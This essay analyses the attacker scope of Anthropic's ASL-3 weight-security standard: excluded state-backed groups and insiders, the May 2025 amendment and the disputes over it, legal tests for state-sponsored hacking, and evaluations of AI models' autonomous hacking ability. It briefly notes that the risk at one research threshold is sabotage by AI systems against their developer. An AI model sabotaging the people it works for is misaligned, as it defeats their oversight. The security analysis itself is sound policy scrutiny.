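Even ASL-3 took substantial effort. Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10% of its staff in security work, which would be 100 to 200 people at a company of 2,000. In the 2026 post, it reported that it had implemented ASL-3 on its own at a reasonable cost. It was much less hopeful about the higher levels, where it thought the necessary protections might be "outright impossible" without collective action. It had recognised from the beginning that a single company would probably struggle to prevent misuse by state-level actors. To show the scale of the problem, it cited RAND's judgement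 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

RAND also expected the top security levels to change how an organisation works. If the weights are kept on a network with no outside connection, researchers cannot work with them from an ordinary laptop and must run every experiment that needs them inside that network, however many security staff the organisation hires.

Feasibility was especially important under the old policy because, as GovAI notes, Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place. If ASL-3 had covered the strongest attackers and Anthropic had been unable to stop them, its own rules would have prevented it from releasing Claude Opus 4. Excluding those attackers kept the commitment achievable. Anthropic later wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.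 A critic could reply that the exclusion had already made ASL-3 easier to meet in a similar way.

The evidence for infeasibility is also weaker than it looks, because RAND's judgement was only about SL5, and SL4 might be enough against many of the ten groups. SL4 is demanding, but two of Anthropic's higher thresholds now come with a recommendation that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with it.

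A more basic objection is that infeasibility does not by itself make the risk acceptable. A developer that cannot protect a dangerous model could decide not to train it, just as a bank that cannot build a strong enough vault can keep less money in it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi makes a related point about the 2026 version of the policy. If Anthropic's recommendations for the industry describe what it would take to keep the world safe, then anything less from Anthropic is presumably not enough. Anthropic's answer is the collective action problem that led it to rewrite the policy. That problem may be real, but it concerns competition between developers, and it would apply equally if the excluded groups stood to gain a great deal.

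### The case for building SL5 now

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, has proposed building SL5 now, and a standard for it appeared in 2026. The main reason to start early is that SL5 takes a long time to build, while a new model can cross a threshold within months.

Suppose that SL5 takes four years to build and that a model a state would make its greatest effort to steal arrives in three. A developer that starts building now leaves the model exposed for one year, compared with four if it waits until the model arrives. If the model takes five years to arrive, starting now means finishing a year early and wasting some money. That is a much smaller mistake than starting late, because the developer can absorb the wasted money but can never get stolen weights back.

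If-then commitments work well when a developer can add the safeguard soon after the model reaches the threshold, as with a new classifier, but they work badly when the safeguard needs special buildings, different hardware and the cooperation of a government. Unclear test results make the problem worse, since a developer might not know that it should have started work on the safeguard until well after the model has passed the threshold.

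Some of the work towards SL5 would be useful long before anyone reached it. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep model weights on isolated networks, and that its limits on outgoing data were helping it prepare. Those limits already make theft harder for ordinary criminals. Early progress would also protect against some of the ten excluded groups, even if Anthropic never added them to its list.

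A developer that moved its research onto an isolated network before its competitors did would probably fall behind them, and attackers could steal a competitor's model instead. It would also be designing defences for models, hardware and attackers that don't exist yet. A sensible compromise might be to build one small facility for the most capable models and protect everything else in the ordinary way. Anthropic has taken the more modest step of running research projects on ambitious forms of security, which may shorten the work later but don't protect any weights in the meantime.

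Someone could accept all of this and still think the exclusion was right for a model that had only reached CBRN-3, because the case for SL5 concerns later models. That case conflicts with the exclusion only if a developer treats the lack of a promise today as a reason not to prepare.

### Which argument carries the exclusion

The uplift and feasibility arguments both support excluding the ten groups today, but they would support different conclusions if circumstances changed. A cheap way to reach SL4 would undercut the feasibility argument without affecting the uplift argument. If testing showed that the groups would gain a lot from the model, the uplift argument would support including them, while the feasibility argument would still support excluding them.

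Anthropic's wording bases the exclusion entirely on uplift. For state weapons programmes, that is a good enough reason at CBRN-3, as long as the chance of a leak is small. It is a much weaker reason for the ten non-state groups, because Anthropic chose them for their resources and hacking skill, its tests did not measure what they would gain, and some of them would be quite likely to pass the weights on. The difficulty of stopping such groups explains their exclusion better. This explanation also fits what Anthropic did in 2026, when it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, partly because it said they would be hard to meet on its own.

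If the uplift argument were sound, the exclusion would be reassuring, because a theft by one of these groups would do little harm. The feasibility argument is less reassuring, since it implies only that Anthropic might not have been able to prevent the theft.

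## Employees and partner companies as attackers

Unlike a criminal gang, an employee of an AI developer does not have to break in. An employee who steals a model may be acting alone, for a rival company or for a government, and the employer often cannot tell which. This makes it hard to classify employees as non-state attackers, even though they are private individuals.

The ASL-3 standard put employees and corporate spies in scope but left out state programmes that compromise an insider, so whether an insider's theft counted as a failure of the standard could depend on whether a state was behind it. An engineer who copies files she had no reason to open may be angry about a missed promotion, a competitor may have offered her money, or an intelligence service may be threatening her relatives. The access logs would look the same in each case. Even the engineer might not know whether a state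 was involved, because a recruiter who claims to work for a rival company may work for a government.

### The amendment of May 2025

Before 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers ASL-3 was meant to protect against. In version 2.2 of its policy, it excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. On its updates page, Anthropic called this a "minor revision" to a footnote.

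The footnote also defines a basic insider as someone with neither standing nor temporary access to "systems that process model weights", and a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access or can request temporary access. The distinction depends on access rather than skill, so a former professional hacker who works in the finance department is a basic insider, while a new engineer who can request an hour's access to such a system is a sophisticated one.

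| The employee is acting | No access to systems that process weights | Has access or can request it |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | In scope | Out of scope |
| For a rival company | In scope | Unclear |
| For a state | Out of scope | Out of scope |

Anthropic put corporate espionage teams in scope and sophisticated insiders out of scope, but did not say which rule applies when a rival recruits an employee who has access.

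### What "internal employees" still covered

After the amendment, Anthropic's promise about its own staff covered only people who would have to get past a barrier before they could steal anything, and left out the employees who would find theft easiest. A covered employee might be an accountant who uses her company login to look for badly configured servers, or borrows a colleague's laptop. Anthropic planned for this, and listed attackers who start with "legitimate but limited access" among the threats it considered.

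Anthropic had controls aimed at sophisticated insiders but did not claim that they would be enough. A second person must approve requests for temporary access to the weights, and under the footnote everyone who can make such a request is a sophisticated insider. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic also said it would remove standing high-privilege access to the weights, give researchers tools that work without direct access, and plant fake weights to catch intruders.

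It is unclear how many people the exclusion covers, because Anthropic did not define "systems that process model weights". On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only the few people who can open the weight files. On a broad reading, it covers anyone who can run their own code on the servers that answer customers' questions, since those servers also process weights. That might be most of the technical staff. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025), Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, leaned towards the broad reading and thought the amendment might greatly reduce the required security.

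He also doubted that a company could be highly protected against organised criminals without being protected against its own engineers, since criminals typically hack an employee and use that person's access. An engineer does have an advantage over a gang with only her password, which still needs her hardware key and a believable reason for the request. But a gang that controls her laptop could wait until she has logged in and received approval, then act through her session. To stop that gang, Anthropic would need many of the same defences that would stop the engineer.

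### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic gave three reasons in the changelog. At CBRN-3, the weapons threshold, a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give many people a model without safeguards. Relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights, so this group did not significantly affect the risk. At AI R&D-4, the research threshold, the danger was sabotage by AI systems, which generally does not depend on theft.

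The argument that theft matters less than jailbreaks is reasonable, but it applies equally to theft by an engineer and theft by a gang, and Anthropic kept gangs in scope. The case for treating insiders differently has to rest on the small number of employees involved.

That number matters a great deal. Suppose that each employee with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of trying to steal the weights and succeeding. With 50 such employees, the chance of at least one theft in a year is

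1 − 0.9999^50 ≈ 0.5%.

With 1,000 such employees, it is about 9.5%. These figures are illustrative and assume that employees act independently and that each new one adds the same risk. Still, they show why "relatively small" is hard to assess without a number, which Anthropic did not give. A small group can also pose a large risk if its members are much more likely to succeed than outsiders.

The reason for AI R&D-4 is valid but limited. Protecting the weights from employees does little to stop a model that is sabotaging its developer, but Greenblatt objected that theft would matter at this threshold too. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher could speed up AI research, and the danger might grow if a less careful or hostile developer obtained it. He also pointed out that ASL-3 security has to be good enough for every model between the threshold that triggers it and the one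 that triggers ASL-4. He estimated that a model could be speeding up AI research about fivefold before Anthropic had to move to ASL-4. A standard that suits a model that has just reached AI R&D-4 might be much too weak for one close to the ASL-4 threshold.

Greenblatt was more sympathetic to the reasoning about weapons. There, he worried that someone might steal the model for another purpose and that it might then spread to people who wanted weapons. This has since become more plausible. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* judged that the incentives to steal Anthropic's weights "just went up significantly" with Mythos, which is very good at finding software flaws. An engineer with no interest in biological weapons could now find plenty of buyers for the weights.

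The best argument for the amendment, which Anthropic did not make in the changelog, may be that protection against researchers is burdensome. To make theft by an engineer really difficult, a company might have to ask a colleague to inspect every command she runs on the weights, or move the work to a network without internet access. Either would slow research every day to stop a rare event. For a model that has only just reached CBRN-3, a company could reasonably decide that the protection is not worth the delay.

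### How RAND treated insiders

RAND put insiders in the same class as cybercrime syndicates and made reducing insider risk a key goal of SL3, the security level for that class. Two of the 32 experts it interviewed specialised in insider threats, but RAND cautioned that not all of the experts supported every conclusion in the study.

Anthropic's amendment therefore made ASL-3 differ from RAND's SL3, although the two standards otherwise cover many of the same attackers. RAND advises companies at this level to treat engineers with access to the weights as one of the main groups to guard against, but Anthropic's standard no longer covered them.

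The two positions can both be true, because RAND considered how someone might steal the weights and Anthropic considered how much harm would follow. Insiders could be among the people most likely to steal a model, even if the theft would add only a little to the danger from jailbreaks. But the same could be true of a skilled gang, and RAND groups insiders with such gangs, which makes it harder to justify excluding only insiders.

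RAND also offered some reason to think insiders are a manageable problem. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture but not terabytes of weights. Most work with a model also doesn't require read access to the full weights, so a company can let researchers use them through an interface that makes copying difficult. If a company did this thoroughly, it would have few sophisticated insiders to worry about.

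### The dispute over the timing

Anthropic activated ASL-3 with the release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, eight days after it amended the footnote. In the announcement, Anthropic described the standard as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers". The standard did not cover a disgruntled engineer with access to the weights, even though such an engineer is a non-state attacker and, by Anthropic's definition, a sophisticated insider.

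The next day, Greenblatt accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" to meet its own requirements. His concern was partly about compliance. Under the policy, Anthropic needed ASL-3 security as soon as it could not rule out that a model required it. If its defences at the time met only the new version of the standard, the company might have been breaking its own rules between deciding that it could not rule this out for Opus 4 and changing the footnote.

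Greenblatt did not claim to have shown a breach, and he suggested several ways Anthropic might have complied. It might have used temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to maintain. A late security review might have found a problem, and the company might have used such measures to cover it until the amendment took effect. Anthropic might also have made its decision about Opus 4 only after 14 May, although that would have left about a week before the release.

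"Quietly" is a little unfair, because Anthropic published the amendment with its reasons and a marked-up copy of the text, and Greenblatt gave it credit for that. He also thought most other AI companies had worse policies. But in the changelog, Anthropic explained only why it considered the change justified, not why it made the change that week. It could have answered most of the criticism by disclosing when it made its decision about Opus 4 and whether its defences met the old standard at the time.

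In the policy, Anthropic promised to commission an outside review roughly once a year of whether it had followed its main procedures, but not of whether the results were good enough. Employees can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. Greenblatt thought the amendment made anonymous reporting less useful, because the easiest way for an engineer to judge the company's security is to ask how she would steal the weights herself. Before the amendment, finding an easy way to do it would usually have been evidence that Anthropic was not meeting ASL-3. Afterwards, she would first have to work out whether someone with less access could do the same.

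### Cloud providers that compete with Anthropic

Employees of other companies also work close to Anthropic's model weights. Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so these companies run machines that hold the weights, which are Anthropic's most valuable files. Each of the three also develops its own AI models and competes with Anthropic.

Oliver Habryka (2025), who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that this arrangement probably broke the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, which he took to include teams at its cloud providers. If a senior executive at a provider ordered a theft, he argued, the team could get physical access to the servers, alter the records of who had been there and read the weights from a machine's memory. He did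 not think Anthropic could prevent this in an ordinary data centre. As evidence, he cited a paper in which Anthropic described the protections needed to make such an attack much harder, most of which he said were not yet standard practice.

Habryka also considered whether these companies might be among the ten or so state-resourced groups that Anthropic excluded. He thought not, partly because the theft would not need a zero-day and partly because a list that included Amazon and Google would almost certainly have more than ten members. The second reason is good, but the first is weaker because the exclusion depends on what a group can develop, not on what it uses in a particular attack. Google has more money than many governments and employs people who find zero-days, so a literal reader could put it on the list.

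Two people from Anthropic replied under Habryka's post. Jason Clinton, the deputy chief information security officer, wrote that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models, with no exceptions for cloud providers. Holden Karnofsky said the attack Habryka described was out of scope because of the May amendment. According to Habryka, Clinton later gave the same answer by email.

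Karnofsky and Habryka then disagreed about who counts as an "insider". Karnofsky understood the word to mean anyone with authorised access, including people at partner companies, and cited a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Habryka thought it meant Anthropic's employees and perhaps its contractors. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that the definition would cover fewer people outside Anthropic than inside it, and that he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access.

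The policy's text supports Habryka on this point. Anthropic attached the footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees", and an executive at Amazon is not an internal employee of Anthropic. The policy also separately requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the standard in a partner company's environment. That requirement would be much weaker if the partner's staff were automatically out of scope.

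Karnofsky then narrowed his position, saying that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He had asked around but still did not know why the footnote referred to systems that process the weights. He said that people at partner companies were in scope if they could reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but said that this was not his decision and that he did not know all the details.

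That left a factual disagreement about whether someone who controls the building can get at the weights. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent security controls, including protection against insiders, approval for access and records of who did what. Another participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which Amazon designed so that its staff cannot read customers' data, and which an outside security company had reviewed favourably. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. Such controls are probably good enough against a dishonest technician but less reassuring against an executive who can order changes to them. Only Anthropic and its partners know how much the controls depend on that executive's honesty.

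There was also the question of whether a cloud provider would ever try. Karnofsky doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. Habryka put the chance that at least one of the three would attempt such a theft within a year at around 6%, and compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. He also imagined a situation in which it might pay. Suppose that 30% of a company's market value depends on having the best model, that stealing the weights makes this 10 percentage points more likely, and that the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is

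0.30 × 0.10 = 3% of the company's value.

The theft would then be profitable on average unless getting caught cost the company more than 30% of its value. But the executives involved would also risk prison, and customers would have good reason to move their data elsewhere, so the real penalty could easily be higher. Habryka considered the attack unlikely and did not think Anthropic was being especially reckless. He objected that Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attackers without making an exception for the members with the best access.

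Anthropic could easily have defended an explicit exception at CBRN-3. A cloud provider with its own advanced models has little to gain from Claude's help with weapons and strong reasons not to publish the weights. Karnofsky said that his main concern at this level was individuals and small groups of terrorists, and that security against most opportunistic attackers was enough to address that threat. This position is coherent, but the security it describes is closer to ASL-2 than to the standard Anthropic had published. He promised to push for a clearer text and added that the policy was probably too detailed to begin with. Anthropic dropped the whole list of attackers in February 2026 without having made clear in the policy who counted as an insider.

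## When a non-state group acts for a state

Under the ASL-3 standard, whether Anthropic promised to stop a theft could depend on the thief's connection to a government. Anthropic did not say how close the connection had to be or what counted as "state-level" backing.

Lawyers and policy researchers have several tests for whether a non-state group is acting for a state. They designed these tests to decide whether a country has broken international law, or which government to hold to account, so the tests don't always suit a company choosing its defences.

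### Legal tests of state control

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out when a state is responsible for someone else's actions. The acts of a government body, such as an intelligence agency, count as the state's own. So do those of a private body that uses government powers given to it by law. Under Article 8, any other group's act counts as the state's if the group carried it out "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state.

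Two international courts have disagreed about what "control" means. The stricter test, effective control, comes from the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua argued that everything the rebels did was therefore attributable to the United States. The court held the United States responsible for its own support, but for the rebels' acts only where it had taken part in them or directed them. Under this test, a state has to control the particular operation, and a group's general dependence on the state is not enough.

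The looser test, overall control, comes from the 1999 appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb tried by the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was acting for Yugoslavia, because that determined whether the war was international and which rules applied. They held that overall control requires a state to help plan or coordinate an armed group's military activity as well as finance and equip it, but not to order each operation. According to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić*, the judges found that courts and states had in practice accepted less control than the Nicaragua test required.

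The International Law Commission played down the conflict because the tribunal was judging an individual's guilt, not a state's responsibility. In 2007, the International Court of Justice kept to the effective control test in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia.

The looser test, overall control, may not apply to most hackers. IRMCT's summary of the tribunal's rulings, *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, shows that the judges reserved it for groups organised like a military unit or militia. For private individuals and groups without that organisation, they required the state to have given specific instructions for the act or publicly approved it afterwards. A hacking company has managers who give orders but does not closely resemble a militia, and a crew that meets in an online chat resembles one even less.

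Suppose a ministry pays a hacking crew's salaries, helps plan its work for the year and asks it in general terms for foreign AI technology. The crew then decides by itself to attack Anthropic. The ministry does not have effective control, because it did not direct that attack. It may have overall control, but only if a court considers the crew organised enough.

Weaker connections meet neither test. Chatham House (2026), a British policy institute, explains that a state does not become responsible under Article 8 just by paying a group, suggesting targets or ignoring its activities. In ordinary English, a group that a government pays has its backing, so Anthropic's word seems to cover many groups whose acts would not legally count as the state's.

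### Healey's and Maurer's scales

Policy researchers wanted to describe these weaker connections too. Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, argued that analysts were too focused on tracing the attacking machines. He thought that policymakers often need to know "who is to blame?" more than "who did it?", and that they could hold a country responsible for major attacks from its territory. His scale has ten categories:

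| What the government does | Healey's categories |
|---|---|
| Tries to stop the attackers, with or without success | State-prohibited, state-prohibited-but-inadequate |
| Knows about the attack and does nothing | State-ignored |
| Encourages or helps attackers who remain in charge | State-encouraged, state-shaped |
| Suggests details of the attack, or orders it | State-coordinated, state-ordered |
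| Attacks with its own forces, which may be disobeying orders or working with outsiders | State-rogue-conducted, state-executed, state-integrated |

Maurer (2019), in *Cyberspace and International Relations*, studied why governments use outside hackers and how they manage them. He sorted the relationships into three types, which Weber (2018) summarises in *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations*, a review of Maurer's book. In delegation, the state hands tasks to a group and keeps effective control over it, as the United States does with its contractors. In orchestration, the state gives money or practical help to a group that shares its goals. Iran did this with students who had previously hacked independently. In sanctioning, which is unrelated to economic sanctions, the state knowingly lets a group carry on. Maurer considered this the usual arrangement in the former Soviet Union,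 where governments tolerated criminals who attacked targets abroad.

Maurer combined the law of state responsibility with research on terrorism, which distinguishes active from passive support. His scheme therefore includes governments that do nothing, while Article 8 leaves them out. He intended the types as simplified models that others could test as more evidence appeared. Weber doubted that the boundaries between the types were so clear, because US security companies work for the government under contract but also help it voluntarily, for example by publishing reports on foreign hackers.

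### i-Soon, a hacking contractor

In February 2024, someone leaked the internal documents of i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for government customers. A year later, US prosecutors announced charges against eight of its employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. They said i-Soon had dealt with at least 43 bureaus of China's security and police ministries, and had billed about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. It did some of this work at a bureau's request. In other cases, it chose the victim itself and tried to sell what it had stolen.

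When a bureau ordered a break-in, i-Soon was acting on a state's instructions, so Article 8 applies. Healey would call the attack state-ordered, and Maurer would call the relationship delegation. The speculative break-ins are harder to classify. No official chose the victim, so these break-ins meet neither legal test, although the company would not have carried them out without government buyers. "State-encouraged" is probably the closest of Healey's categories. None of Maurer's types fits well, because the state did not control the operation and i-Soon wanted money.

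The same employees could have done both kinds of work in the same week. A contractor like this might also steal an AI model without orders, because it could expect several bureaus to want the model.

### APT41, state work and private crime

In 2020, US prosecutors charged five Chinese hackers over intrusions at more than 100 companies and other organisations. Security companies call the group behind the intrusions APT41. Some of the hackers stole source code and business data, while others stole virtual currency from video game companies or used ransomware. According to the indictment, one of them told a colleague that his connection to the Ministry of State Security would protect him unless something very big happened.

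The security company FireEye concluded in 2019 that APT41 spied for the Chinese state and also stole for its own benefit. The group used some of the same private malware for both, and did much of its work against game companies outside normal office hours.

The thefts from game companies look state-ignored on Healey's scale, and count as sanctioning on Maurer's if officials knew about them. They meet neither legal test. Even if the hackers had been government employees, the state would not have been responsible for thefts they carried out privately in the evening, because a state is responsible only for what its employees do in their official role.

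If APT41 stole Claude's weights to sell them privately, the theft would probably still be outside the scope of ASL-3, because Anthropic excluded non-state groups based on their backing and skill, regardless of the purpose of a particular attack. APT41 appears to have had official protection, and the security company Mandiant found that it used a zero-day in livestock-tracking software to break into US state governments.

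### Evil Corp, criminals with official protection

Evil Corp is a Russian criminal group that used malware called Dridex to steal more than $100 million, mostly from banks and their customers. When the US Treasury blacklisted the group in 2019, it said that the leader, Maksim Yakubets, had been working for Russia's security service, the FSB, by 2017, and that his tasks included obtaining confidential documents by hacking. In 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency said that Russian intelligence had asked the group to attack and spy on NATO countries before 2019, and that Yakubets's father-in-law, a former senior FSB official, had used his influence to protect its members.

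The bank thefts were private crimes that the state tolerated. Chatham House thinks LockBit, a comparable ransomware group, would be unlikely to meet Article 8. The spying is different because a specific request from an intelligence service could count as an instruction. *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash, 2026) describes a large middle ground of Russian groups like this one, neither openly directed by the state nor clearly independent of it.

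Evil Corp's protection from arrest could count as state-level backing. But its best-known crimes relied on malicious emails and its own malware more than on zero-days, so it might not have the skill that Anthropic's exclusion also required. If it attacked Anthropic for money, it would probably be in scope as an ordinary cybercrime group.

### North Korean IT workers

North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies, where they use false or stolen identities and send most of their pay home. In December 2024, US prosecutors charged 14 North Koreans over a scheme that had earned at least $88 million in about six years. Their managers had told each of them to earn at least $10,000 a month. Some had also stolen their employers' confidential information and threatened to publish it. In another case, announced in 2025, an overseas member of such a scheme gained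 access to restricted technical data at a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment.

Of the four cases, these workers have the closest connection to a state. The accused worked for companies that North Korea controlled, so the state probably at least delegated the work. If those companies are legally part of the government, Article 8 is unnecessary. If they are not, a court would have to decide whether the state's instructions covered each act. For example, an order to earn $10,000 a month may not cover an extortion attempt that a worker thought of alone.

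At Anthropic, such a worker would count as a state-compromised insider and so be out of scope, even without access to the weights. An ordinary fraudster who got the same job with the same false CV would be in scope. The company could catch either by checking identities carefully and handing over laptops in person. RAND's experts thought placing an agent in a job was probably beyond criminals, but little in the North Korean scheme requires a state's technology. The scheme's main advantage is a large supply of workers who have to obey.

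### Where the tests disagree

The table shows how the tests would classify each kind of attack if the target were Anthropic's weights:

| Attacker | Article 8 | Healey | Maurer | ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-Soon, on a ministry's orders | Met | State-ordered | Delegation | Out of scope |
| i-Soon, hoping to find a buyer | Not met | Probably state-encouraged | No clear fit | Unclear |
| APT41, for private profit | Not met | State-ignored | Sanctioning | Probably out |
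| Evil Corp, for private profit | Not met | State-ignored | Sanctioning | Probably in |
| North Korean worker, on instructions | Met, if needed | State-ordered or state-executed | Delegation | Out of scope |

Healey, Maurer and Article 8 differ most on governments that tolerate criminals. A government that protects criminals from arrest is partly to blame on Healey's scale and is "sanctioning" them in Maurer's sense, but their crimes are still private under Article 8.

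APT41 and Evil Corp get the same result under the legal and policy tests but different results under ASL-3. This is because the groups differ in hacking skill, which is a factor only in ASL-3.

### A firm that steals for itself

Suppose a private firm finds its own zero-days and sells access to phones and computers. It has 120 employees and earns $30 million a year, including $12 million from each of two ministries in its home country. One of its teams uses a new attack chain to steal an AI developer's model weights, which the firm plans to sell to a private buyer. Neither ministry ordered the theft or knew about it.

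If control is the test, this is a private theft. Buying a firm's services is not the same as directing everything it does, and having two customers makes it harder for either to control the firm. The firm would be in scope as a criminal group or a corporate espionage team. This would probably not change if one of the ministries secretly bought the weights afterwards, because a state takes on responsibility for a private act later only if it acknowledges the act and adopts it as its own. Healey's answer would depend on what the government did once it found out. If officials did nothing, the attack would be state-ignored.

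Classifying the firm by funding gives a less stable answer. The ministries provide 80% of its income, so the firm is out of scope if public money counts as state backing, but not if the ministries are seen as ordinary customers. If both contracts ended next year, the firm would have no state funding, but its engineers could still carry out the same attack.

The firm's capabilities make it look like one of the groups Anthropic meant to exclude. It builds novel attack chains with its own zero-days. Its staff and income also exceed the figures RAND gives for a standard operation by a leading state institution, although it could not devote all of them to one theft. If "state-level" refers to capability, the firm's resources are enough to exclude it, regardless of the ministries.

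Anthropic's exclusion required skill and either state resources or backing, so the firm was probably out of scope. This makes sense for a security team, since the defences it needs depend on what the firm can do. State control matters more to a government deciding whether to prosecute the firm or confront another country.

### The problem of not knowing who attacked

A developer under attack rarely knows any of these facts. Suppose an engineer's laptop starts requesting access to the model weights at three in the morning, and the security team finds malware that a Chinese group has used before. The attacker could be a contractor acting on a state's orders, the same contractor acting without them, or a criminal who has copied the malware.

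Chatham House divides attribution into three kinds. Technical attribution traces an attack through malware, servers and patterns of behaviour. Political attribution is a government's public accusation, and legal attribution establishes that a state is responsible under international law. All three are harder when a state uses outsiders, and *Projecting Power* (Mannan, 2020) lists plausible deniability among the reasons states use them. Governments have made many public accusations, but according to Chatham House none has explicitly said that a hacking operation broke international law.

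Finlay and Payne point out in *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks* that a state often cannot respond to an attack without knowing where it came from. A company can at least disconnect a compromised laptop without knowing who attacked it. Not knowing is more of a problem for the company before and after the attack, when someone wants to check whether it meets its security standard.

The people a company hires to test its defences can copy a criminal group's methods, budget and patience, but not its relationship with a government. If they steal the weights with a false job application, they show that the method works. The theft would fall within the security policy's scope only if the group they were imitating was not state-resourced.

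After a real theft, it may take too long to establish whether the group acted for a state, or it may never be established. Britain published its account of Evil Corp's work for Russian intelligence about five years after the period it described. An auditor who reviews a company once a year can't wait that long. Google could not identify the type of attacker behind more than half of the zero-days it counted for 2024. Investigators may also withhold some of what they know because publishing the evidence could expose their sources.

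The company also has an interest in concluding that a gang was working for a state, because such a gang may have been outside the scope of its security policy. Even honest staff might naturally favour that explanation when the evidence is mixed, and the thieves are unlikely to correct them.

### Scope as a design target

The usual reply is that scope is a target for designing defences, not a filter for live attacks. An engineer who designs a bridge to withstand winds of up to 150 kilometres an hour doesn't need to identify each storm below that speed. Similarly, a developer can decide to defend against well-organised criminals, buy the necessary protections and use them against everyone. A hardware key, for example, works the same way regardless of who employs the person trying to log in.

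A security policy's scope is useful even if nobody can identify an attacker in real time. Developers have to decide how much security to build long before anyone attacks, and they cannot do that without some idea of the attackers they expect.

Anthropic's exclusion of state-resourced groups is harder to check after an attack than a bridge's wind limit is after a collapse. Investigators can find out how fast the wind was blowing and compare it with the design. A group's relationship with a ministry is much harder to measure, and it is a poor guide to how strong the attack was. A North Korean worker with a false CV has close ties to a state, while a private firm with several zero-days may have none.

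The reply therefore works best when the target describes what attackers can do. RAND's third class specifies the attackers' numbers, time and budget, so a security team can design against them and a tester can imitate them. "Organized cybercrime groups" becomes useful in this way only after someone has decided what such groups can do, and by then their legal status no longer matters to the design.

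A target of this kind would also make audits easier, because investigators could reconstruct the route to the weights and check whether an attacker within the design limits could have followed it. If the thief used a stolen password and the company had forgotten to require a second person's approval, the defences failed, even if the thief was a spy. An attack that needed four new zero-days and a secret change to the company's hardware was probably beyond the target, even if a criminal group carried it out.

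Some cases would remain difficult. Logs may be missing, and a theft that used one zero-day could be the work of a skilled criminal gang or of a state that didn't need to try harder. ASL-3 covered some criminals with zero-days, so the use of one would not be enough to excuse the company. Auditors would have to judge how difficult the whole attack was, and experts could disagree. But they would at least be arguing about the company's own systems, which they can inspect, rather than about what a foreign official said to a hacker.

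## How AI tools change what non-state attackers can do

When Anthropic wrote its exclusion, it assumed that very few non-state groups could develop novel attack chains that use zero-days. That was reasonable in October 2024, when the work required experts whom few groups could hire. If an AI model can do the experts' work, this skill no longer distinguishes the ten or so excluded groups from everyone else.

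A group also needed state-level resources or backing to be out of scope, and a hacking model supplies neither. AI would therefore affect different groups in different ways:

| Non-state group | Without AI | If AI supplies the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Activists with little money | In scope | In scope, but much harder to stop |
| A gang with state backing that relies on old methods | In scope | Out of scope |
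| A spyware vendor with its own researchers | Out of scope | Out of scope |

Anthropic's promise becomes harder to keep when activists use zero-days, because the company still has to stop them. The promise may also cover fewer attackers, since a gang like Evil Corp could fall outside the standard's scope just by using a better model.

This assumes that a model's work counts as the group's own. It probably should if the group runs the model itself, since the group can look for a new flaw whenever the old one stops working. A group that rents a model from its developer is more like one that buys finished attacks, because the developer can close the group's account.

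### What models can do in tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16.

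A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The institute also estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February, it calculated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models exceeded that trend. The estimate is uncertain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so they can't show where its limit is.

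The simulated network is easier to attack than a real company's because AISI gives the model its first access, nobody defends the network, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, a description that should not fit the network of a developer that meets ASL-3.

The simulation also mainly tests whether a model can link many steps together, whereas Anthropic's clause also requires zero-days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) has more direct evidence on those. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model's hacking ability is "Critical" if the model meets either of two conditions without a person guiding it:

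- It can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks that use them.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

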